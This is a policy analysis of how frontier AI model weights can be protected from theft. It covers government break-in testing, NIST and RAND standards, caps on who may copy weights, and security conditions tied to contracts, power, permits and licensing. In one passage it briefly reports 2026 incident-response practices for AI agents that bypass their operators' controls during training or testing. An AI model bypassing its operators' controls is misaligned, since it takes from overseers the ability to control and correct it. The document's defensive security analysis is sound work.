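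These tests could be expensive. The largest OC4 operation RAND describes costs up to $10 million. A test on that scale at one company would use two-thirds of the $15 million that Third Way reports for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and quarterly tests at several companies would cost many times more. Giving testers full access to designs and code would reduce the cost, as would testing only part of a system each quarter. Even so, a government that promised such tests without providing money or staff would probably deliver much weaker ones.

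Legal authority is another difficulty. A company can invite testers to break into its own systems, but its cloud provider and software suppliers would each have to agree to tests of theirs. The CIA's involvement needs particular care because the law that created the agency denies it internal security functions. Lending experts to another agency's team might be easier for the CIA to defend than leading tests of American companies itself.

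Software flaws known only to a government agency create a conflict within the government. If testers use one on a company's systems, the company will want to repair it, and the agency may lose a tool it uses against foreign targets. But the agency knowingly leaves the company exposed if it keeps the flaw secret. Nevo's rule on rapid repairs favours the company, but the software's maker may have to supply the repair and would then also learn about the flaw.

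### Who would see the results

A full report of a successful test is close to instructions for stealing the weights. RAND's testing measures include no rule on who outside the company should see such a report. Nevo's plan implies that some official would know about the critical findings, since somebody has to enforce the repairs, but he does not say which official.

If only the company sees the testers' report, it can let them look everywhere without fear of punishment, but the public has to take its word that it has fixed the problems. A regulator that receives the full report can insist on repairs, but a company that faces penalties may steer the testers away from its weakest systems. The regulator's files would also be as attractive to attackers as the hub that Rosen and Covino proposed.

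Under a compromise, the testers and a few people at the company would keep the full report. A government agency would receive a summary stating which class of attacker the testers imitated, whether they reached the weights, and how many serious weaknesses remained after an agreed deadline. Anthropic's 2026 framework would have developers give an agency a similar summary of their own tests.

Even this compromise is harder to arrange when the government does the testing. NSA staff who break into a developer's network will know the details regardless of the reporting rules, and other agencies may ask for them. Before agreeing to a test, a company would need to know whether the findings could reach a regulator, a prosecutor or an official who negotiates contracts with it. It would also want to know whether the agency may keep copies of anything it took, including the weights.

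## Federal technical standards for protecting weights

Government testers can show how they got into a developer's network, but they need an agreed description of adequate defences, such as a technical standard, to judge whether the company should have kept them out.

A technical standard is a published specification precise enough that someone can check a product or an organisation against it. Guidance is advice that readers may follow in part or ignore. Certification is an outside assessor's formal statement that an organisation meets a standard. A law creates a duty, which may refer to a standard. For example, a standard can define which staff login methods resist phishing, an agency can recommend those methods in guidance, an auditor can certify that a company uses them, and Congress can require them.

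In practice the categories overlap. NIST publishes both formal standards and documents it calls guidelines, and private companies need not follow either unless a law or contract requires it. Many defence contractors' contracts require them to meet one of the guidelines, SP 800-171, so it works as a standard for them. Industry can also set standards, as payment card companies have done for protecting card data.

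Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared American security regimes in nuclear power, chemicals, health care and other sectors. They identified four elements a regime needs: a capable body to run it, security requirements, checks on compliance, and enforcement. A technical standard supplies the requirements but not the other three. Regimes that were weak in one of the four had more security gaps.

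### Flexible and prescriptive standards

Under a flexible standard, each company assesses its own risks and sets its own security target, while a prescriptive standard requires every company to use the same listed safeguards.

RAND leaned towards the prescriptive approach partly because a company that sets its own target may not protect the public. Standards can also be more concrete when the systems they cover have a lot in common, and RAND gave the examples of standards for industrial control systems and encryption hardware. Frontier developers likewise each have a very large file to protect.

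The labs' published policies show how much companies' own choices can differ. According to Mitch and colleagues, the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on various sources, including SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of controls for federal systems; SOC 2, an accountants' scheme for auditing service companies; an international standard for managing AI; and RAND's own report. The three companies also differed in when they would strengthen security and which controls they would add. These differences make it hard for an outsider to compare the companies, though they don't show that any of them is badly protected.

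RAND warned that a company could follow every instruction in a flexible framework and still be insecure, and that a fixed list could distract a security team from the weak points of its own system.

The better approach probably depends on the level of security. A mandatory list is unlikely to require the wrong controls at SL1 and SL2, where RAND's experts largely agreed. At SL4 and SL5, where they did not, it would be safer to specify the attacker, require the company to pass realistic tests, and leave it some choice of methods. Mitch and colleagues' model for government-enforced standards similarly combines listed controls, required outcomes and adjustments for risk.

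Prescriptive lists also suit weights better than algorithmic insights. A company can keep its weights in a few places and apply the same controls to each, but it cannot do that with know-how. RAND called its later framework for algorithmic insights "descriptive rather than prescriptive".

### General and software security standards

In July 2023, CNAS researchers Fist, Depp and Withers proposed in *Response to OSTP “National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information”* that frontier developers meet at least basic standards "such as the NIST Cybersecurity Framework or ISO 27001". They also wanted government to set minimum cybersecurity requirements for data centres that could train frontier models efficiently.

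The Cybersecurity Framework lists the results that a security programme should achieve, such as controlling access and detecting intrusions. A company describes its current security, chooses a target and plans how to reach it. RAND linked the groups of measures in its security levels to categories in the framework, so a company can use the framework to plan strict protection of weights. It could also use it to plan much weaker protection, because the framework does not specify which class of attacker a company must withstand.

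ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company decides which parts of its business to include, assesses the risks, selects controls and justifies any it leaves out. An accredited auditor can then certify that the company meets the standard. The certificate is useful evidence that the company manages security in an organised way, but a developer could certify the service it sells and leave out the research systems that hold its newest weights.

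Anthropic's preferred standards deal with software. NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) covers how an organisation prepares its developers, protects its code, writes secure programs and responds to flaws. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an industry scheme, calls for records of how and where software was built, so that users can detect a substituted version.

Anthropic called the SSDF and SLSA the "gold-standard" for secure development. RAND was more reserved, recommending the SSDF at SL2 but SLSA Level 3 only from SL4. It also warned that software can meet the SLSA specification while relying on components that do not, and that SLSA does not rule out malicious code from the supplier itself. Neither standard does much to prevent an employee who is authorized to copy the weights from keeping a copy.

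### Standards for government information

For its higher levels, RAND borrowed standards that protect the government's own information:

- SL3 includes the measures in SP 800-171, which contractors use to protect controlled unclassified information. This is material that is sensitive but not secret. RAND also wanted companies to adopt the measures in Level 3 of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a Defense Department programme, once the department had finished defining them.
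- SL4 calls for controls equivalent to FedRAMP High, the strictest baseline in the federal programme for approving cloud services. The company need not obtain the approval itself.
- SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that for Top Secret information in special intelligence compartments.

RAND also used CISA's Zero Trust Maturity Model. A zero-trust network checks each request for access, even from users inside the company's network. RAND matched the model's four stages to SL1 to SL4, so the model comes closest to a single standard that becomes stricter as attackers become more capable.

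These standards draw on decades of government experience, but none was written for model weights. A commercial developer's weights are not normally controlled unclassified information, so SP 800-171 would apply to them only if the company or a new rule extended it. FedRAMP assesses a particular cloud service, so a company could win approval for the service that answers an agency's queries without having its training cluster assessed. The rules for Top Secret material suit documents that a limited number of cleared people read in closed rooms, whereas a commercial model may answer queries from millions of unvetted users.

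RAND filled these gaps with its own measures, such as limits on how much data can leave the location where weights are stored. A policy that cited SP 800-171 or FedRAMP High without these measures would fail to address much of what distinguishes weights from other sensitive files.

References to outside standards also need careful checking. RAND specifies "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6" for the tamper-proof box that would hold weights at SL5, but that federal standard for encryption hardware has only four levels. The error does little harm in a research report where RAND also tells readers to seek specialist advice, but in a binding rule it would create a requirement that nobody could meet.

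### What the agencies issued in 2024

On 15 April 2024 the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* with CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that run AI systems built by someone else. They advised these organisations to harden the interfaces for accessing model weights, disable unneeded communication hardware, and isolate weight storage, for example in a separate enclave or a hardware security module.

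This advice resembles RAND's measures for the higher levels but lacks their numerical limits. The agencies left each organisation to decide how far to isolate its weights. Frontier developers were not the main audience because they mostly run their own models, but Mitch and colleagues list the document among the sources for the labs' security frameworks.

NIST followed in July with SP 800-218A, a supplement to the SSDF for generative AI and powerful general-purpose models. President Biden had ordered it in Executive Order 14110, and it did much of what Anthropic had requested a year earlier. NIST added a task to the framework: protecting weights from unauthorised access and modification. It recommended storing weights separately from training data, monitoring them, and giving people only the access their work requires. It also recommended that developers add further measures in proportion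 to the risk, such as encryption, approval by several people or an environment with no outside connection.

On the same day, the US AI Safety Institute at NIST released the first draft of AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. One of the draft's seven objectives for developers was to manage the risk of model theft. The institute advised developers to consider who might try to steal a model and how, and to take this into account before developing the model further.

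Of the three documents, the draft AI 800-1 comes closest to RAND's method because it starts from the attacker. SP 800-218A is more specific about safeguards. A developer could use AI 800-1 to decide how much protection a model needs and SP 800-218A to choose some of the measures, but neither includes criteria an inspector could use to judge whether the resulting protection was good enough.

### Standards after 2024

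The three documents were voluntary. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the instruction behind SP 800-218A but did not itself withdraw the publication. That month the AI Safety Institute issued a second draft of AI 800-1. Later in 2025, when Mitch and colleagues described how government might enforce AI security, they still wrote that it could draw on NIST standards "if developed".

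NIST has since worked on broader documents, including a preliminary draft profile, released in December 2025, that applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, the draft covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI in defence and protection against attacks that use AI, and it ranks desired results by priority. The profile is not binding, but Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs might use it to judge whether a company had taken reasonable care.

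NIST's 2026 draft, SP 800-239, covers data centres that train and run AI models. NIST invited comments until 25 September. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* explains that NIST treats security as a responsibility shared by operators, tenants and model owners, but focuses more on operators. That emphasis helps protect against intruders who attack the building or its machines, but helps less in deciding which of a developer's own researchers may copy a model, since the operator does not manage them.

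According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices in 2026 for cases where AI agents bypass their operators' controls during training or testing. The former AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, developed the practices with the NSA's centre and CISA.

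RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) contains the most detailed list of controls written specifically for weights. It sets out 262 controls against organised criminals and insiders, adapted from the SP 800-53 catalogue, and estimates that companies could introduce them in stages over six to 12 months. The *SAFEAI Full Report* from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, also recommends controls from the same catalogue for threats to AI systems.

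Many controls in SP 800-53 leave values, such as how often a company must review its user accounts, for the organisation or a supervising body to set. Government could therefore keep wording that auditors already know and set stricter values for frontier weights.

### Limiting who can copy the weights

Most of these documents rely on the principle of least privilege, under which people get only the access they need for their work. The wording of this control matters, so the table summarises each document's provisions on who can access or copy weights.

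| Document | The control, in brief | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework | Apply least privilege and divide sensitive duties | Whether the company follows its own plan |
| ISO 27001 | Restrict access to information under the company's access policy | Whether it follows that policy in the areas it chose to include |
| SSDF | Let only authorised people and tools reach stored code | Whether actual access matches the approved list |
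| SLSA | No rule on reading or copying weights | Nothing on this point |
| SP 800-171 | Limit systems to authorised users and the functions they need | Accounts and permissions on the systems covered |
| CMMC Level 3 | The SP 800-171 rules, with tighter control of devices and transfers | The same, with government assessors |
| FedRAMP High | Least privilege, with detailed rules on accounts | Accounts and permissions for the approved service |
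| Top Secret rules | Require a clearance and a need to know | Each person's clearance and reason for access |
| *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | Harden interfaces and isolate storage | Whether these measures exist, but not whether they are sufficient |
| SP 800-218A | Apply least privilege to weights and consider approval by several people | Whether a limit exists, but not whether it is low enough |
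| AI 800-1 draft | Assess and manage the risk of theft | Whether the developer made an assessment and acted on it |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Grant access for a limited time, with a reason and a colleague's approval | Records of requests and approvals |
| RAND, SL3 | Let at most 20 people make copies, with several approvals for each full copy | The number of people able to copy, and the approval records |

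If a lab lets 300 researchers copy its weights and an inspector objects, the lab can answer under most of these documents that all 300 need the access. The inspector then has to argue about how the lab organises its research. RAND's SL3 limits this access to 20 people, so the lab would be in breach whether or not all 300 need it.

Mentioning weights by name does not make a rule easier to check. Another RAND catalogue of controls includes the instruction to "restrict access to authorized personnel only", which a company could satisfy on paper by authorising everyone.

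An inspector could not rely on the official list even under the stricter rule. A lab might name 20 people who can copy the weights while 40 administrators can give themselves the same permission. The inspector would need to check the storage system's settings and try to copy the weights from an account that should not have permission.

RAND allows two other kinds of access at SL3, because research requires more than one kind, but caps each separately. At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a system that limits its output, and at most 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network. Without these caps, a lab could meet the limit of 20 and still leave hundreds of people able to extract the file in small pieces.

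RAND's figures are precise but may be wrong. Its experts could not agree on a number, and its report does not derive the figure of 20 from evidence about leaks. Some of its sample figures also conflict. For systems where researchers run their own code, RAND suggests limiting total output to less than 1 per cent of the size of the weights per year, but it also suggests that up to 50 researchers could each have a quota of one gigabyte a month. For a one-terabyte model, the yearly limit would be about ten gigabytes, but a single researcher could take out 12 and all 50 could take out 600. RAND offers these figures only as examples, and a standards body would have to reconcile them before making them binding.

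### Will standards age, reward paperwork or help attackers?

Critics object that technical standards age quickly. Much of the technology for protecting weights is new, and RAND expected its recommendations on AI-specific defences to change rapidly. Standards can also be slow to arrive. RAND's SL3 included the requirements of CMMC Level 3, which the Defense Department was still defining when the report appeared in May 2024. The rule establishing them took effect that December.

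Some controls go out of date faster than others. Requiring two people to approve a copy and capping the number of people with access do not depend on a particular chip or program. A limit on outgoing data is less durable because better compression would weaken it. A standard could keep lasting rules in its main text and put technical values in an annex that NIST reviews every year. Requirements for companies would then change only where the threat or the technology had changed.

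The objection about paperwork is stronger, because a company can write policies, collect signatures and pass an audit without making its weights much harder to steal. Defence contractors long assessed their own compliance with SP 800-171, and the Defense Department created CMMC because it did not trust the results. Fist and colleagues similarly warned that developers who optimise for a particular test of dangerous capabilities can make it less informative. They wanted outside evaluators whose pay did not depend on the result, which would be equally sensible for security auditors.

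Audits have some value because many thefts exploit ordinary failures, such as outdated software or a forgotten copy of the weights. At SL3, RAND gives a company two days to install critical security updates on staff devices, and an auditor can check records to confirm that it did. But an auditor cannot tell from records whether separate defences would withstand a skilled attacker, so a standard for the higher levels should require break-in tests as well as audits. The cost of break-in tests is one reason to reserve them for the most valuable models.

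Strict standards, like licences, also favour companies that can afford them. Mitch and colleagues warned that such standards could slow American developers while rivals in China faced no similar rules. They recommended matching requirements to both the risk and the organisation's capacity. The two can conflict, because a small company may own a model that a foreign state badly wants. There is then a stronger case for giving the company government help than for weakening the standard.

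Finally, attackers can learn from a published standard what defences to expect. If every lab must limit copying to 20 people, a foreign intelligence service knows it needs to find those 20. It could probably guess this already, since restricting access is common practice and RAND has published its own security levels in detail. Designers of encryption systems assume that an enemy knows how the system works and keep only the keys secret. Security for weights should likewise work even when its general rules are public.

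Some details need to stay secret, including the names of people with access, the layout of the storage system and any weaknesses testers have found. RAND recommends treating important parts of the weight security system as sensitive at SL4. NIST could publish the required controls and the class of attacker they should stop, and put any tests based on secret intelligence in a restricted annex for cleared assessors. Companies without cleared staff could follow the public part but would have to trust the assessors' judgement on the rest.

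## Security as a condition of contracts, energy and permits

Most standards for protecting model weights are voluntary, so a developer needs a reason to adopt the expensive ones. Some policy researchers wanted government to provide that reason by attaching security conditions to public benefits such as contracts, loans and permits. A company that does not want these benefits can ignore the conditions.

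The case for these conditions is that companies protect their model weights less than the public would want, so government should give them more to gain from security. Much of the harm from a stolen model may fall on people outside the company, while strong security costs the company money and slows it down relative to competitors. The Institute for Progress made a similar argument in October 2024, adding that companies lack the expertise to stop the most capable attackers.

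### Who bears the harm

A developer whose model is stolen still has a working copy and can keep serving customers. Its losses depend on who stole the model. A rival company that sold cheap access to it would take customers away, so the developer would bear much of the damage. A foreign intelligence service that used the model to plan cyberattacks might never compete for customers, and most of the damage would fall on the victims of those attacks.

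Developers therefore have the least commercial reason to secure their weights against states, which are also the most expensive attackers to stop. They still have some reason to, because a state could give the weights to its own companies, which might then compete with the developer.

Critics of the argument reply that companies already have strong commercial reasons to protect their weights. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the non-profit Palisade Research and used to work on security at Anthropic, largely agreed in a February 2024 talk, written up as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024). He recalled that Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-time people in 2022 to a few dozen by the time of the talk, with plans to double. No law required that growth. Ladish thought existing incentives might take companies to SL3 on RAND's scale, and a few perhaps to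 SL4, but were very unlikely to take any to SL5. He described both this and his estimate that most labs were then between SL2 and SL3 as informed guesses.

### Whether security slows a company down

Basic measures such as physical login keys and prompt software updates cost a frontier developer little, so they hardly affect its position in a race. Higher security levels could affect it more because they are expensive. Ladish guessed that reaching SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, though he warned that he had no well-calibrated estimate.

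Strict security also reduces flexibility, which money cannot easily replace. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 site that could be built now, with proven technology, to run finished models. RAND recommends such sites for national security and emergency response, but concedes that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for many other uses. Fixed software would seriously handicap a company that changes its product every few weeks.

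Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI told The Washington Times that people in the industry often resist security work because they fear China will catch up. He called this an illusion because, in his view, China was already stealing what American labs developed. If he is right, a lab that neglects security may gain on its American rivals without adding to the US lead over China.

### Gladstone AI's account of the labs

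The best-known claims about poor security inside AI labs come from Gladstone AI, which investigated the labs in coordination with the State Department. It met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other leading developers. In June 2024 its chief executive, Jeremie Harris, told The Washington Times that lab staff took their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work. The team also learned of people running experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision. Edouard Harris added that security was "far lower" at smaller labs.

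A state that has stolen a model for military or intelligence use has good reason not to enter it in a public ranking. But the security official whom an insider had described as unconcerned about Chinese theft reasoned that nobody in China could have stolen the lab's work, because no Chinese model had matched its results on public leaderboards.

These second-hand accounts have serious limits. To protect its sources, Gladstone would not say which labs had which problems. Working in a café does not show that anyone had weights on a laptop. Edouard Harris said American AI technology was "being stolen on a routine basis", but the newspaper reported no specific theft. Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond. The State Department said Gladstone's assessment did not necessarily represent the government's views and was one of many sources it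 might use. Gladstone had also called for new legal controls on AI that year, so it had a policy case to support.

Gladstone's founders later published a longer investigation, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), which also covers data centres, their hardware and software suppliers, and personnel security. They redacted parts of it, so readers still cannot check everything.

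The Institute for Progress quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying in 2024 that most technology companies were "far from operating in a way that would make [stealing models] more difficult". Meta publishes many of its own weights, which gave him a reason to play down what secrecy can achieve.

Even if all of Gladstone's accounts are accurate, they do not establish why security was poor. They are better evidence that labs underestimated the risk than that competition forced them to accept it. The official who trusted the leaderboards seems to have misunderstood the threat, and a better briefing might have changed his mind at little cost. The incentive argument, by contrast, concerns a company that understands the danger and still decides that protection is not worth the expense.

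Better incentives may not be enough. Ladish pointed to the F-35 fighter, whose designs cost the United States more than $50 billion. The government badly wanted to protect them, but Chinese hackers stole many of the plans, partly by breaking into less secure contractors first.

### Two labs and one permit

The earlier example of two equal rivals, now labs A and B, can also show how a benefit could change a company's choice. The figures are again invented. Strong security costs a lab $50 million a year and saves it $20 million a year in expected losses. A lab that adopts it alone also loses $40 million a year in business to its faster rival. The government then offers any lab with strong security a faster building permit, worth $100 million a year.

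| What the labs choose | Result without the offer | Result with the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep ordinary security | A: 0, B: 0 | A: 0, B: 0 |
| Only A adopts strong security | A: −70, B: +40 | A: +30, B: +40 |
| Only B adopts strong security | A: +40, B: −70 | A: +40, B: +30 |
| Both adopt strong security | A: −30, B: −30 | A: +70, B: +70 |

Without the offer, each lab is better off by 70 if it keeps ordinary security, whatever its rival does. With the offer, each is better off by 30 if it adopts strong security. The permit has to be worth more than 70 to change a lab's choice, because it must cover both the net cost of security and the business the lab fears losing.

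If ordinary security at each lab also exposes the public to 200 of expected harm, strengthening security at both labs spares the public 400 and costs the labs 60. The government then has good reason to make the offer, provided that the faster permits do not harm the public more than the stronger security benefits it.

The reply about commercial motives can also be tested with the table. Suppose that strong security saves a lab 60 in its own losses instead of 20. Both labs would then gain 10 if both adopted it, but a lab that acted alone would still lose 30. A much smaller benefit would change their choices, and an agreement that each could verify might do so too. Even a large commercial motive can therefore be insufficient, because a lab would adopt strong security on its own only if it saved more than 90.

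### Conditions in government contracts

On 20 July 2023, the day before the White House announced the voluntary commitments, Fist and colleagues at CNAS proposed requiring frontier labs to meet minimum standards if they wanted federal contracts. The standards included good cybersecurity, risk assessments, careful release and an independent internal audit team. They called this "a potential middle ground between voluntary and mandatory standards". They wanted one set of rules for all agencies, for example through the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs most federal purchasing. They saw the contract conditions as a complement to the licensing they also wanted from Congress.

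A contract condition needs no new regulator. The contracting agency writes the requirement into the contract, the company confirms that it complies, and the agency can withhold payment or end the contract if the company does not comply. A contractor that lies about its compliance to get paid may also be liable under the False Claims Act.

A security condition in a government contract influences a company only as much as the company wants the contract. Fist and colleagues expected government to become "a likely significant customer", but in 2023 and 2024 frontier developers sold mostly to private buyers. In the example above, a contract that brought a lab a profit of 20 would be far too small to change its choice.

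CNAS also wanted the conditions to cover cloud computing companies, and Anthropic recommended the same five days later. This matters because a large cloud provider may earn far more from government than any AI lab does, so it has more to lose. It may also host several labs in the same buildings. If it installs better locks, screens its technicians and checks its hardware to keep its federal business, every lab that rents those machines is protected, including labs that sell nothing to government. The provider may also find it simpler to run all its sites to one standard than to two.

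But a provider could meet strict federal rules in a separate government cloud and leave its commercial data centres unchanged. Amazon Web Services built an isolated cloud for the CIA's top-secret work, and the Institute for Progress thought it highly unlikely that Amazon had designed it for large-scale AI training. To prevent this, the condition would have to cover every site where the provider holds frontier weights, not just the service that government buys. Fist and colleagues' wording suggests this broader scope, since they would have companies adopt the practices "for frontier models" in return for contracts.

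### Power in exchange for security

Tim Fist, the first author of the CNAS submission, later helped develop a more valuable offer at the Institute for Progress. In June 2024 the institute launched a series on how to build AI data centres in the United States, power them with new energy technologies, and speed up the development of security technology for AI. The series overview, *Compute in America* (2024), asked whether private companies had enough incentive to develop this security technology. Fist wrote the second and third parts with Arnab Datta, who works on energy policy.

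In Part II, published in October 2024, the Institute for Progress forecast that the largest computing clusters would need about five gigawatts of power by 2030, as much as several large nuclear reactors produce. It estimated that AI data centres worldwide might need 130 more gigawatts by then, while American power generation was on course to grow by only 30. Because power would be scarce, companies would want help getting it.

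The institute recommended that the next generation of clusters aim for SL4, with plans to go further later, and that companies work with US intelligence agencies on the technical problems. In its conclusion, it briefly suggested "special compute zones", such as former coal sites, where government would speed up permits for on-site power and share the cost of new generating capacity. In return, every data centre in a zone would have to meet minimum security requirements.

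Part III, from early 2025, turned this suggestion into a plan. That January, President Biden had issued an executive order that offered federal land for AI data centres and set some initial security requirements, which the Institute for Progress considered too weak. Under the Institute's plan, government would help finance new power plants, approve projects faster and use the Defense Production Act to prioritise turbines and transformers for data centres. Those who build, run or use the data centres would have to secure their supply chains, staff, hardware and networks against the most sophisticated attackers. In *Compute in America*, a talk with the same title as the series, Datta (2025) said that if government can offer faster and more certain energy development, "it can require adequate security in return".

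The institute's security goal was stricter than the standards it listed. It wanted companies to follow FedRAMP High, Level 3 of the Pentagon's CMMC scheme and several NIST publications, but RAND places most of these at SL3 or SL4. A company could comply with all of them and still be unable to stop a leading state's top-priority operation. The institute acknowledged that the standards were only a baseline, and proposed that government agencies also help companies directly. The NSA, the CIA, the FBI and others could test data centres with the most sophisticated attacks they knew, help to screen staff, and guard or track shipments of equipment. The institute named fewer agencies for this work in its March 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan.

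### How much a faster permit is worth

Cheap electricity alone would not persuade a company to accept strict conditions, because power costs little compared with building a data centre. The Institute for Progress put the cost of building one at about $45,000 per Nvidia H100 chip, or $11,250 a year over four years. Powering one chip costs about $552 a year, or 5 per cent of that annual building cost.

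Saving time is worth much more, because expensive chips earn nothing until they have power. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt data centre in the United States more than $500 million over its life, or over 5 per cent of its total value. Delays can last far longer than a year. Datta described the Cardinal-Hickory transmission line, whose public regulatory process began in 2014. It won its approvals in 2019 and 2020, but lawsuits helped delay its completion until 2024.

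On these figures, a company might accept security costs of a few per cent of a project's value to open a year earlier. It would be much less willing to spend a third of its budget, Ladish's guess for SL5. The two percentages measure different things, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that faster permits are more likely to persuade companies to adopt SL3 or SL4 than SL5. The offer would be more attractive if companies otherwise faced power delays of several years.

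The bargain also depends on permits staying slow for everyone else. If Congress sped them up for all data centres, government would have little left to offer companies in return for better security. In July 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's order and issued a new one to speed up permits for large data centres. A government that wants data centres built quickly would also find it hard to refuse a company that offers weak security.

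The Institute for Progress suggested exempting some projects from environmental review, or limiting the review, and using secrecy rules to keep some assessments confidential, which would make it harder for opponents to challenge projects in court. Faster permitting could therefore harm neighbours and wildlife, and a fair assessment of the plan has to consider that harm alongside the security benefit.

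### Holding companies to the bargain

The institute cited earlier programmes to show that government often attaches security conditions to public money. The strongest precedent is the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises chip factories. Applicants had to show how they would protect manufacturing secrets and research data. The Commerce Department can demand regular reports and take money back from companies that break the rules. Grants to make the power grid more resilient had a weaker condition, that projects "should be in alignment with" cybersecurity standards. A 2009 grid modernisation programme required recipients to carry out comprehensive cybersecurity plans.

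A grant is easier to take back than a permit. Once a company has built a five-gigawatt site, officials who find poor security can hardly threaten to close it, because that would leave an enormous investment idle and perhaps cut off customers. Knowing this, the company may let its defences slip after the site opens. The government would keep more leverage if it released loans in stages and required the company to pass a break-in test before each payment. The institute proposed a staged loan structure for energy projects, though to share financial risk rather than to enforce security. After the last payment, the government would need some other benefit to withhold, such as priority for the site's next expansion.

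### A lab that builds abroad

A lab could avoid these conditions by selling only to private companies and training its next model in a Gulf state, in a data centre that a sovereign wealth fund has paid for. It would have no federal contracts, so a purchasing rule would not apply to it, and it would need no American permit. In the example with two labs, its rival might still accept the permit and strengthen its security, but this lab would keep ordinary security and gain 40 in business. The condition would then protect only the rival's model and reward the lab that left its own exposed.

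Companies could realistically build abroad instead. The Institute for Progress reported that Gulf states were offering cheap power and capital, and companies were looking there for both. It also gave reasons why companies might still prefer to build in the United States: the country had the best data centre engineers, many large companies had promised to cut emissions and would struggle to do so on Gulf oil and gas, and thieves were less likely to succeed where American intelligence agencies could respond. The last reason matters to the public, but by the institute's own argument, companies give such protection too little weight in their decisions.

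Chips give the government more leverage. If the lab depends on American chips, the United States can make their export conditional on good security at the foreign site. The institute noted that a January 2025 Commerce Department rule would have capped how many chips many foreign data centres could receive, though the department announced that May that it would rescind the rule. Export conditions could also cover American cloud providers that operate overseas. A lab that cannot train a model without American chips has no practical way to refuse such a condition, so it would work much like a legal requirement for that lab.

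### The institute's 2026 recommendations

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI research. The Institute for Progress responded in August with *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, which contains 23 recommendations. One is that the Pentagon, intelligence agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and federally funded research centres agree on guidelines for protecting weights from theft and test those guidelines in a government facility. In two others, the institute asks Congress to ensure that the country has enough electricity for AI and that companies can build data centres there.

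A prototype would address a weakness in the 2025 plan, which called for companies to stop the most sophisticated attackers although no one had yet shown that a large commercial data centre could do so. If the government first tried the guidelines in its own building, it would learn what they cost and how much they slowed researchers down, and could then judge what to require for a permit.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, presents a version of the institute's proposals for a wider audience. In line with the incentive argument, one of the institute's criteria for choosing policies is to avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious labs. Under the purchasing rules CNAS proposed in 2023, labs would have had to improve their security in order to sell AI to government. The 2026 plan would instead let CAISI pay labs directly for priority research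 and security work, such as stronger teams for monitoring models. The FBI, the NSA and the CIA would also help companies to limit who knows sensitive information, and to track and mislead industrial spies, including AI agents.

Direct payment suits a lab that wants neither a permit nor a large federal customer, but the proposed sums are small. The institute asked for at least $84 million a year for CAISI's entire budget, including staff and model testing. If CAISI spent a quarter of that on security at five labs, each would receive about $4 million a year. That might pay for some specialists and equipment, but not for rebuilding a data centre.

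## Legal requirements triggered by compute or capability

A mandate, unlike a security condition, covers every developer that crosses a threshold set in law, even one that wants nothing from government. Researchers proposed several mandates in 2023 and 2024. President Biden imposed a limited one by executive order, and California's legislature passed a stronger one that the governor vetoed.

### Reports, standards and licences

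Under a reporting duty, a company has to tell the government how it protects its weights. It complies by answering truthfully, even if its security is so weak that half its staff can copy them. If the law sets a security standard, the company's protection has to meet it, and a regulator or court can penalise a company that falls short. A licence goes further because training or deploying a model without one is illegal, so the company has to satisfy the regulator before it starts.

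The timing of government intervention matters more for weights than for most regulated products, because a fine may lead a company to repair its defences but cannot recover stolen weights. Of these duties, only licensing requires an official to approve the defences before the weights exist. It also demands the most of government, which needs inspectors who can judge a developer's security quickly because thousands of expensive chips sit idle during the review.

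Each legal duty also needs a trigger. A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers plan that number in advance for technical and financial reasons, so they and the government know before training whether the duty applies. A capability threshold depends on what the model turns out to be able to do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon.

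### The case for licensing development

In their July 2023 submission to the White House, Fist and colleagues at CNAS asked Congress to create a regulator for frontier AI that could enforce minimum standards. The regulator would license the deployment of frontier models and, ideally, their development, because models can spread through theft or internal leaks as soon as they exist. Developers would need a licence before starting a training run that used more than a set amount of compute. To get one, they would have to show that they met safety standards, for example by assessing risks and bringing in outside evaluators.

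Those examples do not include protecting weights, which CNAS addressed mainly through recommended practices for labs and minimum cybersecurity standards for data centres. The government would track data centres capable of training frontier models efficiently, and operators would have to verify the identity of customers who used very large amounts of compute. CNAS expected these checks to affect far less than 1 per cent of cloud users.

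*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the connection between licences and theft more explicit. Fist was an author of both texts, so they are not independent. The paper's 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, think tanks and universities, and a note says that none of them necessarily endorsed every claim.

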